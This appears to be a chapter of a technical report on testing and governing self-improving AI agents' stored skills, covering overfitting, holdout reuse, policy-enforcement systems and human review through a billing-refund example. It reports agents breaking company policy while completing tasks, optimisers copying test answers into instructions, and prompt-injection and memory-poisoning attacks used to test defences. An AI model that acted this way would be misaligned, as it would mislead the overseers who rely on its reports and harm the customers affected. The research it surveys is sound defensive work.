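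A larger set of familiar cases can even do harm, because it makes a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose a strategy fails on 1% of familiar tasks and 40% of tasks of a new kind, and 10% of future work is of the new kind. Its failure rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, but a test on familiar tasks gives about 1%. With 10,000 such tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, well below the true rate. Ten tasks of the new kind would almost certainly expose the problem, since the chance of passing all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, but the company can't collect them until it knows that the new kind exists.

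### How much of a gain carries over

A learning method overfits when it picks up patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) measured overfitting in agents' skills in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* They compared five methods that revise a skill repeatedly, including SkillOpt, and a sixth in which the model writes a skill once. All six used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the same training, validation and test tasks from six benchmarks. The test tasks stayed hidden until each method had chosen its final skill.

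Piao and colleagues measured each skill's gain against the same agent with no skill. This matters because the training and test tasks differ in difficulty. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent without a skill solved 42.5% of the training tasks but only 27.5% of the test tasks. Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none.

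| Benchmark | How the test tasks differ from the training tasks | Skills that improved in training | Kept all / part / none of the gain | Average change in the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | New tasks, same types of operation | 6 | 0 / 5 / 1 | −9.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Other code repositories | 6 | 0 / 5 / 1 | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Other medical specialties | 6 | 3 / 3 / 0 | −0.5 |
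| SciVisAgentBench | Other families of data | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.2 |
| RBioBench Clinical | New tasks, some of the same software packages | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | +3.4 |
| RBioBench Omics | New tasks, some of the same software packages | 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | −2.5 |

The individual results are rough because the test sets contain only 17 to 40 tasks. The largest success, on RBioBench Clinical, came from solving one more training task and one more test task. Some of the loss may also be due to luck in training that did not recur. Still, 10 of the 36 skills left the agent with a lower test score than it had with no skill.

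The table doesn't show gains shrinking as the test tasks get further from the training tasks. The largest average loss was on SpreadsheetBench, where the test tasks repeat familiar operations, and there was almost no loss on HealthBench, where they cover new specialties. Piao and colleagues caution that six benchmarks are too few to tell whether distance explains the gap. HealthBench and SciVisAgentBench also draw their validation tasks from specialties or data families absent from training. This may have led the methods to choose skills that carry over, but with so few benchmarks that is only a guess.

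Two edits from one SkillOpt run on RBioBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, show how overfitting can enter a skill. In round 2, SkillOpt added general checks, such as whether all required files exist and have the right number of rows and columns. Training success rose by 2.5 percentage points and test success by 10. In round 9, it changed an instruction to create summary files "when required" into an instruction to create one for every task. Training success rose by 5 points, but test success fell by 5. Ranking the edits by training gain would therefore have favored the one that lowered test success.

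That run also shows why a company should keep testing the agent without a skill. With SkillOpt's final RBioBench skill, the agent solved 15% of the training tasks, compared with 42.5% without a skill. SkillOpt's rule for accepting an edit compares the new skill only with the previous one, so SkillOpt can keep improving a skill that the agent would do better without.

Another experiment varied the distance between training and test tasks within one benchmark. In *SKILLEVOREG*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had SkillOpt revise a spreadsheet skill over eight passes through 80 training tasks. They tested the revised skill on two further sets of 40 tasks that called for the same kinds of operation. One set used workbooks like those in training, while the other had more workbooks with several sheets, formulas that link sheets, and merged cells.

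| Skill | Validation tasks solved | Tasks solved with similar workbooks | Tasks solved with different workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 28.3% | 50.8% | 12.5% |
| After pass 1 | 65.8% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| After pass 4 | 54.2% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| After pass 8 | 59.2% | 61.7% | 37.5% |

Nie and colleagues emphasise the change between passes 4 and 8, when success rose by 7.5 points on similar workbooks and fell by 9.2 on different ones. But pass 4 had the best result on different workbooks and a poor one on similar workbooks. Between passes 1 and 8, neither success rate changed by more than two points, and all the figures come from a single learning run. A more practical problem is that the validation score was highest after pass 1, so a company that used it to choose a version would have taken a skill that solved 35.8% of the tasks with different workbooks, although a later version solved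 46.7%.

### Whether a judge can spot overfitting

A language model might be able to spot overfitted skills by reading them, if they contain telltale details such as a fixed column name. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each finished skill on five qualities. The most heavily weighted was whether the skill described a reusable procedure or hard-coded details of particular tasks. Each benchmark had seven entries, including the researchers' own method, and pairing them within benchmarks gave 126 comparisons. In 108 of these (86%), the skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score. Ten of the other 18 pairs had tied test scores.

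The 86% overstates how well the judge can compare ordinary skills. The researchers' own method had the best test score on every benchmark, so a judge that rated it highest would correctly order every pair that included it. On SpreadsheetBench, the judge rated that method far above the others, which accounts for 6 of the judge's 13 correct orderings there. Among the remaining skills, it ordered 7 of 15 pairs correctly, about as many as random guessing would.

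The judge did worse on single edits. Piao and colleagues had it predict the effects of 45 edits and compared its ranking with the measured changes in test success. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on RBioBench. The judge predicted that both the round-2 and round-9 edits would be harmful. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the test scores, since a single task changes the score by 2.5 points. Even so, a company deciding on a single edit should test it by running it, and could use such a judge to pick out finished skills for closer inspection.

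### Writing a fresh skill for each task

Piao and colleagues' own method, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), stores only a guide to writing skills, with no task details. The guide's six parts cover how to read the task, choose tools and sources, write a procedure, check the result, trace a failure and repair the output. For each task, the model writes a new skill from the guide and the task's files. The agent uses that skill once, and the system then discards it. The Anti-Persistence agent also discarded its guidance, but it wrote that guidance from stored records of similar tasks, which GSO does not use.

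When a task fails in training, the model identifies which part of the guide should have prevented the failure and edits only that part. The edit stays if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. One lucky fix with nothing broken is therefore enough to keep an edit, a much weaker requirement than SAGE's statistical test.

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But unlike the other methods, GSO checks its output during the test and may retry once. The researchers therefore treat the result as a comparison of whole systems, and the advantage might come largely from the retry. GSO lost 5.2 points of its training gain on HealthBench, so it can overfit too.

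A useful guide for the billing agent might require it to establish what the customer bought before refunding any money. The café skill would then name the payment provider, and the train-ticket skill would name the railway's order records. GSO's starting guide also includes an instruction to stop and state what is missing when the evidence is insufficient, which would suit a refund the agent can't justify. However, the guide is itself a stored strategy shaped by past failures. If those failures all involved restaurants, the model may never add the step that travellers need.

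### When a held-out set starts to steer the edits

An optimiser can also overfit to the tests used to choose between edits, even if it never sees a test case. Suppose the billing company holds back 100 cases, half of which call for a refund. An optimiser proposes 101 worthless rules, each based on an irrelevant detail such as the digits in the transaction number. For each rule, it learns only whether the rule was right on more than half of the cases. It reverses the rules that did worse and combines all 101 by majority vote.

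Each adjusted rule is right on about 54% of the held-out cases by luck, and the majority vote is right on about 79%. On new cases the vote is right half the time. The 101 answers have leaked enough about the held-out cases to produce a high score without any knowledge of refunds. An optimiser that keeps whatever scored well and builds on it does something similar more slowly, without being designed to.

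*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a deliberately harsh test of this effect. An optimiser proposed changes to an agent's memory and its search for evidence, then validated them on the same 20 questions it had used to propose them. Averaged over five runs, the validation gain reached 24.4 percentage points and diverged from the gain on 100 separate test questions.

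The theory of this problem predates language-model agents. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which lets an analyst ask any question about average results but restricts what the answers reveal. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, which makes it hard to infer anything about a single held-out case. An analyst can ask a very large number of questions, but the protection runs out after a limited number of large disagreements.

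*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), from the same line of research, mentions a related method by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt for competition leaderboards, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their score each time.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the idea to agents that revise themselves. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision to the optimiser: which edit it accepted, if any. Later edits can then depend on the held-out set only through the sequence of past decisions, so REUSE sets its standard of evidence high enough to cover every sequence that could have occurred. In round t, after p acceptances and with K edits proposed in each round, every edit gets the error allowance

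δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where α is the accepted chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The test of each edit is the same coin-toss comparison of wins and losses that SAGE uses with λ = 1.

The allowance shrinks fast. If α = 0.05, with one edit per round and each allowance split evenly between the coin-toss test and a lower limit on the size of the gain, an edit with no losses needs 8 wins to pass in the first round. In round 20, after three acceptances, it needs 29 wins, which would be a gain of 29 percentage points on a set of 100 tasks.

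Sun and colleagues used much larger sets, of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. In runs of 200 rounds, a small language model revised a program that classifies types of forest cover. Up to 20.7% of the edits that competing methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final program performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor's. This was a single classification task, and few companies have thousands of agent tasks with known answers. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) calculates how large a validation set needs to be, using a similar argument about the states a skill library can reach.

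Restricting the answers also deprives the optimiser of useful information. In the CoEvoSkills experiment, pass-or-fail feedback alone brought little benefit, while diagnoses of the failures helped. To compensate, REUSE gives the optimiser separate development data that it may inspect freely.

Thresholdout and REUSE both assume that the held-out set is a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. They can keep the company's 60 refund cases from influencing the edits, but all 60 will still be duplicates.

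### Making the tests less familiar

A company can split its development and test cases by group instead of at random. If it develops the refund rule on restaurants and tests it on railways, the error will appear. If it splits the cases by bank or by size of payment, the rule may pass in every group. To choose a useful split, the company therefore needs some of the knowledge missing from the rule. Splitting by date requires less insight, because the company can simply develop the rule on cases up to June and test it on cases from July and August. That would catch the problem if a railway joined the card scheme in July, but not if it joined in September.

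*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose test tasks differ from its learning tasks in planned ways. It has 30 families of six tasks. The agent learns from three tasks in each family, and its skill library is then frozen and tested on the other three. In one test task, the need for the skill is hidden inside a broader request. Another contains a tempting shortcut that passes superficial checks, and the third requires several skills together.

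In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with skills that people had written and revised them as it learned. When it repeated the learning tasks with the finished library, it solved 51.1% of them, compared with 37.8% without skills. On the new tasks, it solved 38.9% both with and without the library. Rerunning only the old tasks would have suggested a 13-point gain that did not appear overall on the new ones. As in the earlier experiments with raw records, Lei and colleagues also found that trajectories often helped more than the skills distilled from them.

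**Altered cases** take less work to make than new ones. Someone could turn the café record into the missing test in a minute by changing the merchant to a railway and giving the two charges separate order numbers. SkillEvoReg, Nie and colleagues' system, automates this step. After an edit, a language model looks for an assumption the edit introduces and changes a past task to challenge it. The system then runs the old and edited skills on both versions of the task. It counts a regression only if both skills handle the original, the old skill still handles the altered version and the edited skill does worse on it. In one case involving software package dependencies, the old skill scored 1.0 on the altered task and the edited skill scored 0.8.

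Across the experiments, this check found 12 regressions and led to 9 repairs, but those counts don't show how many regressions it missed. By design, it also can't find a fault that the old skill already had. If every version of the refund rule mishandles train tickets, the check won't flag the error.

Some test cases should call for no action. With 60 duplicates and 20 deliberate purchases, a rule that always refunds scores 75%, which may look respectable. A rule that never refunds handles all 20 deliberate purchases correctly but misses all 60 duplicates. The company therefore needs separate results for the two groups. It also has to remember to include deliberate purchases in the tests, and a clerk who deals with customers may be more likely to do that than the model that wrote the rule.

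**Leakage checks** look for test or training answers copied into a strategy. In Jiang, Chu and colleagues' *HarnessEvolve* (2026), the optimiser is given the correct answers so that it can compare a failed attempt with a successful one, and it might write those answers into the agent's instructions. A separate language model scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for copied questions and answers, and the system rejects any edit that scores above 0.8 or adds more than five worked examples to a file. On a company's own set of questions about telecom networks, the final agent answered 86.9% correctly with these checks and 80.1% without them. The comparison covers one dataset and one model, and it doesn't separate the effect of the leakage check from that of the limit on examples.

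The refund rule would pass a leakage check because it contains no customer's name, amount or answer from the café record. The assumption it took from that case is harder to recognise than copied text. HarnessEvolve's later tests offer limited protection against such assumptions. An edit must not lower accuracy on the batch of tasks that prompted it, or lower it by more than 2.5 points on either of the two previous batches. All three batches consist of training tasks. The system then chooses among the accepted versions using one validation set, which it may use after each of up to 20 passes.

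**Regularised edits** make overfitting less likely before any testing. SkillEvoReg hides random parts of the current skill while the optimiser writes an edit, then restores them, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording of existing instructions. If the edit makes the skill much longer or more fragmented, a model may merge, rewrite or delete the new instructions and closely related ones. On SpreadsheetBench, the final skill from SkillOpt alone solved 47.0% of test tasks. Success rose to 57.5% with the hiding step, 55.5% with the complexity control and 59.25% with the complete system, which also produced a much shorter skill.

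Results were mixed on SkillEvolBench, where Nie and colleagues let an agent go through its learning tasks a second time. Its success rate on the new tasks was 31.7% after one pass, 29.4% after an ordinary second pass and 33.3% after a regularised second pass. These differences are small, and on tasks that hide the skill inside a broader request, the agent succeeded less often with regularisation than after either ordinary pass.

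On LiveMathBench, a mathematics benchmark, regularisation appeared to do harm, with SkillEvoReg's final skill scoring 30.2%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary SkillOpt. In 92 of the 217 test questions, the correct option stated that a stronger result could be proved. SkillOpt had repeatedly reinforced a preference for that option, while SkillEvoReg trimmed the repetition. Those 92 questions accounted for 85.7% of the late decline in SkillEvoReg's score. The preference is of little use outside this benchmark, but it helped on the held-out questions because they shared the quirk of the training questions.

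Fresh tasks avoid the problem of repeated use because the optimiser could not have adapted to them. They take more effort to prepare, since someone has to establish the right answer for each. They are also only as varied as the work that has arrived so far.

### What a record can't show about actions never taken

Past attempts can also be used to simulate new strategies with little computation. In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Google developed this approach for agents that search for better programs or mathematical constructions through hundreds of attempts. The stored strategy in their system is code that determines which earlier attempts to build on, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop.

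Dream-RSI records each live search as a tree, where each node is an attempt with its score and each branch links an attempt to one that built on it. To test a new strategy, Dream-RSI starts at the root with the rest of the tree hidden. When the strategy chooses an attempt to continue, the replay reveals the recorded next attempt and its score. No agent has to run, so the system can test many strategies quickly. Strategies score higher if they reach good recorded results in fewer attempts. The system uses the best one in the next live search, which adds another tree to the collection.

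If the strategy chooses an attempt that the earlier search never continued, the replay returns nothing. Suppose the old search abandoned a branch after three poor attempts and the fourth would have been a breakthrough. A strategy that continues the branch gets no credit in replay, because the record has no fourth attempt. Dream-RSI also scales each result against the best score in the tree, so no strategy can get credit for beating it. Replay can show that the agent might have reached its best result sooner, but not that another approach would have found a better one.

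Zheng and colleagues state that each new strategy is never worse than the old one on average replay score. This holds by construction, since the old strategy is among the candidates and the system picks the highest scorer. The replay result doesn't guarantee a better live search, because a live agent may produce a different program each time it continues from the same point, while the replay always returns the same one.

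The live results are therefore the important evidence. On two of four tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, Dream-RSI matched a fixed strategy with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it found code that performed 2.09 and 1.44 times better with a similar number of attempts. For a statistical algorithm, the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro made 317 calls instead of 550 and produced a program that ran faster on average across six held-out datasets. However, the average improved only because of one dataset, and the program was slower on the other five.

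Testing strategies on more history seemed to help. On one graphics task, performance reached 1.90 when strategies were tested on all the recorded trees and 1.59 when they were tested on only the latest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a single tree is easier to overfit, but the agent with the full history also made more calls (786, compared with 430).

In another experiment, Dream-RSI improved the software around Claude Opus 4.8, raising its score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5% to 80.9%. The search scored every version on those same tasks, so some of the improvement may be due to overfitting.

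The billing company would face the same limits if it tested a new rule on its logs. Suppose the rule tells the agent to ask how many tickets the customer bought. The agent has never asked that, so the logs contain no answers. The company could collect some by having the agent ask in a random 5% of cases, which adds one message to each of those conversations. Out of 1,000 pairs of matching charges, that gives 50 answers. If one pair in ten is a deliberate purchase, only about five of those answers would come from customers who wanted both tickets.

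## Checking a strategy against policy rules

A strategy can do well on fresh, varied tasks even though the company forbids it. Suppose the billing agent learns to open the accounts of a customer's relatives to see who travelled with her. It would make fewer wrong refunds on train tickets, and a well-chosen test set would show the improvement. But if the company's privacy rules bar the agent from opening one customer's account to settle another's query, the strategy is unacceptable however well it scores.

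Performance tests show whether a strategy works, while a policy check shows whether the company permits it. The answers can differ in either direction:

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | Refund of a duplicate $18 lunch | Refund of a duplicate $340 hotel bill without the approval that the company requires |
| Wrong outcome | Refund of a $5 train ticket that the customer wanted | Refund, without approval, of a second $340 hotel room that the customer wanted |

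Agents often complete a task while breaking a rule, so a test of task success alone would pass runs that violate policy. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) tested a web agent on tasks with safety risks in six web environments, including an online shop and a code-hosting site. The agent complied with policy in 22.8% to 67.9% of the tasks it completed, depending on the environment.

### From a sentence to a checkable rule

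"Refunds above $200 need approval" is clear enough for a clerk, but a program needs to know when to check, what to compare and what to do next. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small rule language from these parts. In their example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. The refund limit fits the same pattern:

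| Part | Refund limit |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent is about to call the refund tool |
| Condition | The amount is above $200 |
| Response | Hold the payment and ask a person to approve it |

AgentSpec can also stop the task, run a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. Stopping suits actions that are never acceptable. If an action is sometimes right, it is better to ask the user.

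Suppose a hotel charges a guest $340 twice and the payment provider confirms the mistake. The stored strategy calls for a refund, but the amount is above the limit, so the program holds the payment until a clerk approves it. In the train case, the second ticket cost $5, so the refund breaks no rule and goes through at once. The policy rule delayed a correct refund and let a wrong one through, but it worked as intended both times because its purpose is to keep large payments under supervision.

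Writing the limit as a condition also forces the company to settle details that the sentence leaves open, such as whether the limit applies to each refund or to a customer's total for the day. The company must also decide how to handle actions that no rule mentions. AgentSpec lets the agent proceed unless a rule's conditions hold. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and blocks every tool call that no rule explicitly allows. Blocking by default is safer for an agent with many tools, but every legitimate action then needs a rule that allows it.

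### What a check at admission can settle

Before a strategy enters memory, a checker can scan its text or code. It can reject a workflow that issues large refunds without an approval step, or a function that calls a tool the agent is not allowed to use. Rejecting such a strategy early keeps the agent from repeatedly retrieving it and being blocked when it tries to use it.

The refund strategy, however, contains no amount. "Refund the second charge" complies with the limit for the lunch but breaks it for the hotel bill, and the checker can't determine which applies until the agent has a particular customer. Progent therefore evaluates each rule just before a tool call, with the actual values in place of the variables. Written guidance also needs this later check because the model may not follow the text that the checker read. Ding and colleagues describe research in which a stored skill looked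 harmless by itself but did harm when combined with other things the agent had saved. Tests on the running agent found failures that reading the skill had missed.

Many skills come with a list of the tools and data they use. Zhou and colleagues count permission management among the machine-readable contracts that connect agents to outside services. For the refund skill, the list might include looking up accounts, querying the payment provider, and issuing refunds of up to $200 without approval. Software can easily compare this list with the company's rules. But the list is only the author's claim, and the code may do things that aren't on it.

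Ding and colleagues describe a formal method for checking such a claim. It tries to prove that a skill's code stays within its declared capabilities, using two techniques from software verification:

- Abstract interpretation analyses a program for whole ranges of values at once. If the refund function passes any amount straight to the refund tool, the analysis finds that amounts above $200 can get there without approval. If the function has a branch that requests approval above $200, the analysis can show that only amounts up to $200 reach the tool by the other branch.
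- Bounded model checking explores every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It could find a sequence in which the function requests approval but pays before the answer arrives.

A proof of this kind covers every amount, not just those someone chose for a unit test. But it applies only to the part of a skill that runs as ordinary code, not to what a language model decides after reading the instructions. Ding and colleagues add that the proof does not establish whether the agent had the right to use the stored information that supplies the skill's values. For example, the refund function might correctly pay into "the account on file" when the account in the agent's memory is one the customer closed last year.

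Permissions can also lapse while the strategy that relies on them stays in memory. Suppose a customer lets the agent cancel a trial subscription in March, and the agent saves a workflow that still cancels her subscriptions in September. Ding and colleagues reviewed the literature and found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them during operation, let them expire, or audit whether a current permission covered a past action. Only 72 of the 435 works they coded deal with authority at all.

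A memory can even weaken a rule without anyone intending it. Ding and colleagues cite research in which routine conversations gradually widened what a stored preference covered, so that a liking for fast checkout could turn into permission to skip confirming a purchase. A company can guard against this by keeping its policy rules outside the memory that the agent rewrites. Progent applies fixed company rules before those for the current task, and no task rule can allow an action that a company rule forbids.

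### Three enforcement systems in tests

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Their counts for each category add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run. In two categories, the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Of the other 364 programs, the rules flagged 333 and missed 31. When the researchers inspected the flagged programs, they judged 58 of the 333, about one in six, to be harmless. Since every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary work.

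In a second test, an agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without AgentSpec, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that rules can stop hazards known in advance. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, excluding any wait for a person to answer, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

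ShieldAgent is designed for long policy documents, such as handbooks. A language model extracts rules from the documents, rewrites them in formal logic and groups them by the actions they govern. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and establishes the facts they depend on, partly by asking language models yes-or-no questions. A program then checks whether those facts satisfy the rules.

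ShieldAgent makes its final decision by comparing taking the action with not taking it. It assigns each option a probability proportional to e^W, where W is the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies. The action passes if its probability exceeds that of inaction by at least a set margin. Chen and colleagues weighted the rules because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute would block many good actions.

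The drawback is that one rule can outweigh another. Suppose the $200 limit has a weight of 2 and a rule to refund confirmed duplicates promptly has a weight of 3. For the $340 hotel bill, refunding without approval satisfies only the promptness rule, and waiting for approval satisfies only the limit. The two options have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, respectively, so with a margin of zero the payment goes through without approval. A company that wants a firm spending limit should enforce it separately.

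Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on safe and unsafe recordings of AWM, a web agent that reuses workflows from earlier tasks. They produced one group of unsafe recordings by planting misleading examples in the agent's memory and another by altering web pages. The memory group resembles a faulty stored strategy more closely than anything in the AgentSpec tests does. ShieldAgent classified 90.4% of that group's cases correctly, with false alarms on 5.6% of safe ones, and took 31.1 seconds per case. For altered web pages, the corresponding figures were 91.7%, 4.0% and 33.8 seconds.

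The results were weaker when ShieldAgent ran alongside the agent and gave it feedback at each step. Averaged over the six environments, the share of completed tasks that broke the policy fell from 54.6% to 36.5%. ShieldAgent may have missed some violations, and the agent may have failed to change course after a warning. A system that holds each action until it passes the check, as the refund limit does, would prevent the agent from continuing despite a warning.

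Progent writes new permissions for each task. A language model reads the user's request and allows only the tool calls the request seems to need. For a customer who asks for receipts, these might be account lookup and email, but not refunds. Progent could therefore stop the train refund even though it is within the company's limits. If the customer had asked why there were two charges, the model might have allowed refunds, including the mistaken one.

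As the agent learns more, the model can propose new permissions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules P′ allow. Progent adopts the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, looks for a counterexample. If the old rules allow refunds up to $200 and the new ones up to $100, it finds none. If the new ones allow refunds up to $500, it finds a refund of $300, for example, and the change needs approval. In one benchmark, only 6% of changes did. Under this scheme, a strategy that the agent retrieves halfway through a task cannot quietly give it a new power.

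Shi and colleagues tested Progent against instructions that attackers had hidden in material the agent reads, such as emails. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The test setup approved every change automatically, so the approval step did not contribute to these results. These results probably overstate how well Progent would stop a faulty strategy, because a planted instruction often calls for a tool unrelated to the user's request, while a bad refund strategy uses the same tool that a refund request requires. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

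| Test | Violations without the system | Violations with it | False blocks or alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, code | – | 31 of 364 programs unflagged | 58 of 333 flagged programs | About 3 ms |
| AgentSpec, household | 0–79% of hazardous tasks completed, by category | 0% | Safe-task success down 4.4 points | About 1 ms |
| ShieldAgent, recorded | – | 8–10% of all cases misclassified | 4.0–5.6% of safe cases | 31–34 s per case |
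| ShieldAgent, live | 54.6% of completed tasks | 36.5% | – | – |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | Little change in ordinary task success | Not reported |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% of attacks succeed | 3.9% | Little change in ordinary task success | Not reported |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Also, when violations are rare, even a checker with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 billing tasks break a rule, and a checker catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the other 990. It raises about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false.

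### Fixed rules and rules that a model interprets

A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same values, runs in milliseconds, and lets a clerk see exactly why it held a payment. It needs a definite value to compare, such as an amount or a tool name. A requirement to treat customers fairly has no such value, so someone or something has to interpret it.

Giving a language model the whole policy and asking for a verdict is quick but unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o classified 73% to 76% of cases correctly this way and identified fewer than a third of the violated rules. When they asked it about one rule at a time, it found 69% to 75% of the violated rules but raised false alarms on 15% to 18% of safe cases. This method flags a case if any rule seems violated, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of rules. With 20 rules and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each,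 independently of the others, 18% of safe cases would trigger at least one.

A model can also write a rule once, after which a person reviews it and a program applies it from then on. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky cases, and the rules caught 87.26% of the remaining risky code. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision (the share of flagged cases that were unsafe) and the share of unsafe cases they caught. The second measure is usually called recall, which the paper separately gives as 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of unsafe cases.

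A reviewer could fairly easily spot the errors in these rules. One rule, meant to protect important configuration files, recognised only the files and directories named in the examples. Another, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Nobody can correct such mistakes in advance when a model interprets the policy anew for each action.

Some rules apply exact logic to uncertain facts. If a model judges three facts from emails and gets each right 95% of the time, all three will be right in about 86% of cases, assuming its errors are independent. In the other 14%, the rule uses at least one wrong fact, even if its logic is perfect. A rule that reads the payment provider's confirmation from a fixed field avoids much of this uncertainty.

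### Where correct enforcement still fails

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Completeness is harder to achieve because rule writers must foresee a harm to forbid it. A rule that requires the provider's confirmation would stop the $5 train refund, but someone would first have to think of writing it. Lowering the approval limit to zero would catch the refund without that foresight, but it would also hold up every correct refund.

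Blocking unlisted actions doesn't help here either, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't prevent harm done using only the actions a task needs. Their tests left out two travel tasks in which misleading information steered the agent from one legitimate hotel to another.

Rules also go out of date. Suppose the company lowers its limit from $200 to $100, but a stored workflow contains its own copy of the old figure. The agent will then issue a $150 refund without approval unless a separate check at execution uses the new limit. Strategies that refer to a central rule are safer than strategies that copy it. Lists within rules also need updating. One AgentSpec rule stops the household robot from pouring liquid onto any object not listed as safe to get wet, so a new object that can safely get wet stays off limits until someone adds it to the list.

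A correct, current rule can still fail if it receives wrong facts. If the refund tool reports amounts in the customer's currency, a €190 refund can pass a $200 limit even though it is worth $218.50 at an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro. In Wang and colleagues' money-transfer example, the user wants to send $100 to his son Bob but may also know another Bob, so the family rule protects him only if the software identifies the right one. The source of a fact also matters. If the agent fills in the field for the merchant's confirmation from its own summary, the rule checks that summary instead of the merchant's actual reply.

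Finally, steps that are each acceptable can do harm together. Suppose the agent issues a $150 refund, crashes, and restarts from a state saved before the payment. Ding and colleagues describe how an agent may then word its repeated request slightly differently, so the outside system treats it as new. The customer receives $300 for a $150 charge, although each refund was below the limit. A rule that total refunds must not exceed the original charge would catch this if the checker keeps a running total. Progent's conditions cover only the values of a single call, while AgentSpec's can also cover the trajectory so far. To count a refund issued in last week's conversation, the checker would need the payment records.

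Combinations of permitted steps can put private data at risk as well as money. Suppose the agent is allowed to read a customer's home address to confirm her identity, and to email a merchant a summary of a disputed charge. If the summary includes the address, the agent has disclosed private information through two permitted steps. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier system, FIDES, that attaches confidentiality labels to data and tracks them through the agent's operations. This could stop the email, but someone must first label each source of data, because an address in an unlabelled file would still get through.

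## Human spot-checks

The main reason to have a person review stored strategies is that they may know something missing from the agent's memory, test cases and written rules. For example, an agent might store the rule "if two charges have the same merchant and amount within 24 hours, refund the second". A billing clerk who has travelled with her family would see that the second charge may be legitimate, because she knows that people buy tickets in pairs. But she can catch the error only if she is shown the right information about the right strategies and is still paying attention when the bad one comes up.

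### What a reviewer needs to see

Read alone, the refund rule sounds sensible. The clerk has a better chance of finding the fault if three other things appear beside it.

| What the clerk sees | For the refund rule | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy, in the words the agent will read | The one-sentence instruction | Vague or overbroad wording |
| The cases it came from | The café lunch, with the payment provider's confirmation | Evidence that the agent used but left out of the rule |
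| Its stated limits | None | Missing preconditions |
| A new case where it would apply | Two train tickets bought a minute apart | A situation where the rule gives the wrong result |

The new case should be a random recent task that would trigger the rule, not another restaurant made up by a language model.

The clerk also needs to know what the strategy will do outside the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information. Such requests usually show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Similarly, "Refund the second charge" omits an important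 effect if a refund from the railway also cancels the ticket.

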